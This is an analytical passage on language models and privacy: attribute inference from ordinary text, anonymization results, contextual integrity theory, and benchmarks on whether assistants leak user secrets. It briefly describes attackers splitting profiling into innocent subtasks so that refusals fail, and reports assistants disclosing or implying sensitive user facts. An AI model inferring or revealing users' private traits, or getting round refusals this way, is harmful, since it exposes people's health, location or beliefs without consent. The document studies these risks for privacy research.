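To prevent the guesses themselves, a developer would have to remove the general knowledge behind them. In another of Staab and colleagues' examples, a commenter remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade, which reveals their approximate age. To block that guess, the model would have to lose the date of the landing, the age at which children start school, or the ability to subtract. Slang, bus fares and school systems can reveal where someone lives, so the model would have to lose its knowledge of these too. It would then be of little use for travel advice or history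 homework. Removing hazardous biology is more manageable because a developer can name the subject to remove, whereas almost any knowledge about how people live could support a guess about someone.

Training a model to refuse such requests leaves its knowledge intact but may not work well. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because an attacker can split the work into summarizing, searching and ranking, which all have many innocent uses.

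Changing the text seems more promising than changing the model, although the usual software for masking names and places isn't enough. In Staab and colleagues' test, this software only reduced GPT-4's accuracy at guessing locations from 86 to 55 percent. Wen and Li tried several methods on 143 interviews that at least one system had identified. Ordinary masking lowered average accuracy from 75 to 62 percent. Accuracy fell to 35 percent when a small model, trained on examples of successful attacks, chose which passages to remove. The model removed only 2.6 percent of the characters, but these could include the details that make an interview worth reading.

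### Contextual integrity

Differential privacy and deletion both focus on which data a model's knowledge came from, while a rival account of privacy focuses on whether information is going where it should. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy depends on the norms of particular settings, even for information about what people do in public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that some of these norms concern what people may reveal in a setting. For example, a patient may appropriately tell a doctor about a physical condition, but the doctor should not ask about the patient's salary. Other norms concern who may pass the information on.

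In a 2022 paper on language models and privacy, Brown and colleagues list five features that determine whether sharing information is appropriate: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms the sender shares it. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable exchange into a violation. In one of their examples, Bob texts a support line during a mental health crisis. The counselor may alert others if Bob is a danger to himself or someone else, but must otherwise keep the conversation private, no matter how many records contain his story.

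Brown and colleagues point out that people remember secrets and protect them by judging whom to tell. In their view, a model should be called "privacy-preserving" only if it guarantees that a user's data can't appear, or be inferred, outside the context the user expected. By this standard, the Melbourne guess could well be a violation, because the commenter was complaining to other commuters about traffic, not telling an advertiser where they lived.

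However, training language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public, as Brown and colleagues recommend, would not prevent the guess. It would exclude Alice's messages about her divorce, but not a guide to driving in Melbourne. A model trained only on such guides and encyclopedias could still infer where the commenter lives.

It can also be hard to say what type of information someone has shared. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses this problem for bare GPS coordinates, which seem to fall outside the norms of contextual integrity because they have no apparent meaning. A remark about a hook turn is similar, since some readers will see only a complaint about traffic and others will see a location.

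There is some evidence that people do judge inferences by who receives them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a system had inferred from their own chats. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and were mostly comfortable with them, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They then rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of the same inferences:

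| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Outside apps that act for the user | 2.34 |

The inferences and their evidence were the same in each case, so the differences must come from the recipient or the purpose. This fits contextual integrity well, though 18 regular ChatGPT users can't represent everyone.

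### Can assistants keep a secret?

If privacy depends on context, an assistant could know a secret and protect it by not telling the wrong people. Current assistants are unreliable at this. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier test, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), larger models and deeper reasoning have not solved the problem for workplace assistants, although training models to reason about contextual norms reduces improper disclosure. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to share sensitive information after seeing other agents do so.

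An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose it books a hotel for a user with diabetes and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A travel coordinator could guess that the user has diabetes, even though the message never mentions it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 950 cases built from routine tasks like this one. The assistant's memory contained records that pointed to one sensitive fact about the user, such as a health condition, religion or financial trouble. Another model then read the assistant's reply and made three guesses about the user.

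The table gives the results for assistants with instructions to protect the user's privacy. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. To allow for lucky guesses, the last column subtracts the success rate without the sensitive records in the assistant's memory.

| Assistant | Stated the fact | Reader could infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
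| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without the instructions, readers could infer the fact in 19 to 61 percent of cases. The instructions barely reduced how often assistants met the user's real requirements, so it seems assistants can be more discreet without becoming less useful. For example, an assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medical supplies.

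This experiment combines the two approaches to privacy. Contextual integrity explains why telling the travel coordinator is wrong, and the subtraction compares results with and without certain records, much as differential privacy does. But these records are in the assistant's memory, not its training data, so private training would not protect them.

### The case against calling it a privacy violation

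Dwork and others used smokers and census predictions to argue that inference from population patterns is not a privacy violation. The argument is a good one, and it applies easily to the Melbourne comment. The link between hook turns and Melbourne is public knowledge to which the commenter contributed nothing, and the commenter posted the only other clue. It is hard to see how a developer could have leaked a fact about someone whose data it never held.

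The narrower meaning is also more practical, because a promise of privacy should be one that somebody can keep. Developers can keep a promise about single training records, but the height example shows that they cannot promise a useful model will never help anyone guess a secret. Banning all such guesses would also be absurd in ordinary life, where people constantly notice accents and guess ages.

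Supporters of contextual integrity can argue that its norms may treat a neighbor who notices an accent differently from a company that profiles millions of people. Lermen and colleagues observe that their models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognize, and that the main change is that profiling now costs less. A differential privacy guarantee for the training data doesn't distinguish the neighbor from the company. But contextual integrity requires someone to decide what the norms are, and it offers no simple formula for doing so.

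The two sides agree about most of the facts. Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy's formal guarantee holds even when several people's records contain the same secret. Defenders of differential privacy accept that an inference can raise a smoker's insurance premiums. Neither side has to believe that private training would stop a model from guessing Melbourne from someone's writing.

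*Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) describes a discussion in which a legal expert listed deriving new private information from scattered data as one way models can violate privacy. Participants disagreed about whether models could do this, but the experiments on Reddit and Hacker News show that they can. It is less clear how much models rely on memorized records to name individuals, and this seems to vary considerably between models.

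The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about what "privacy" should cover, which affects whom people hold responsible. If privacy concerns only training records, the Melbourne commenter has no complaint against the developer of a privately trained model. If it also covers inferences, the commenter may have a complaint against whoever requested the guess, and perhaps against the company that supplied the model. Companies could avoid some of this confusion by promising something more specific, for example that no single training record will noticeably change a model's answers, or that an assistant won't reveal a user's illness to a hotel.
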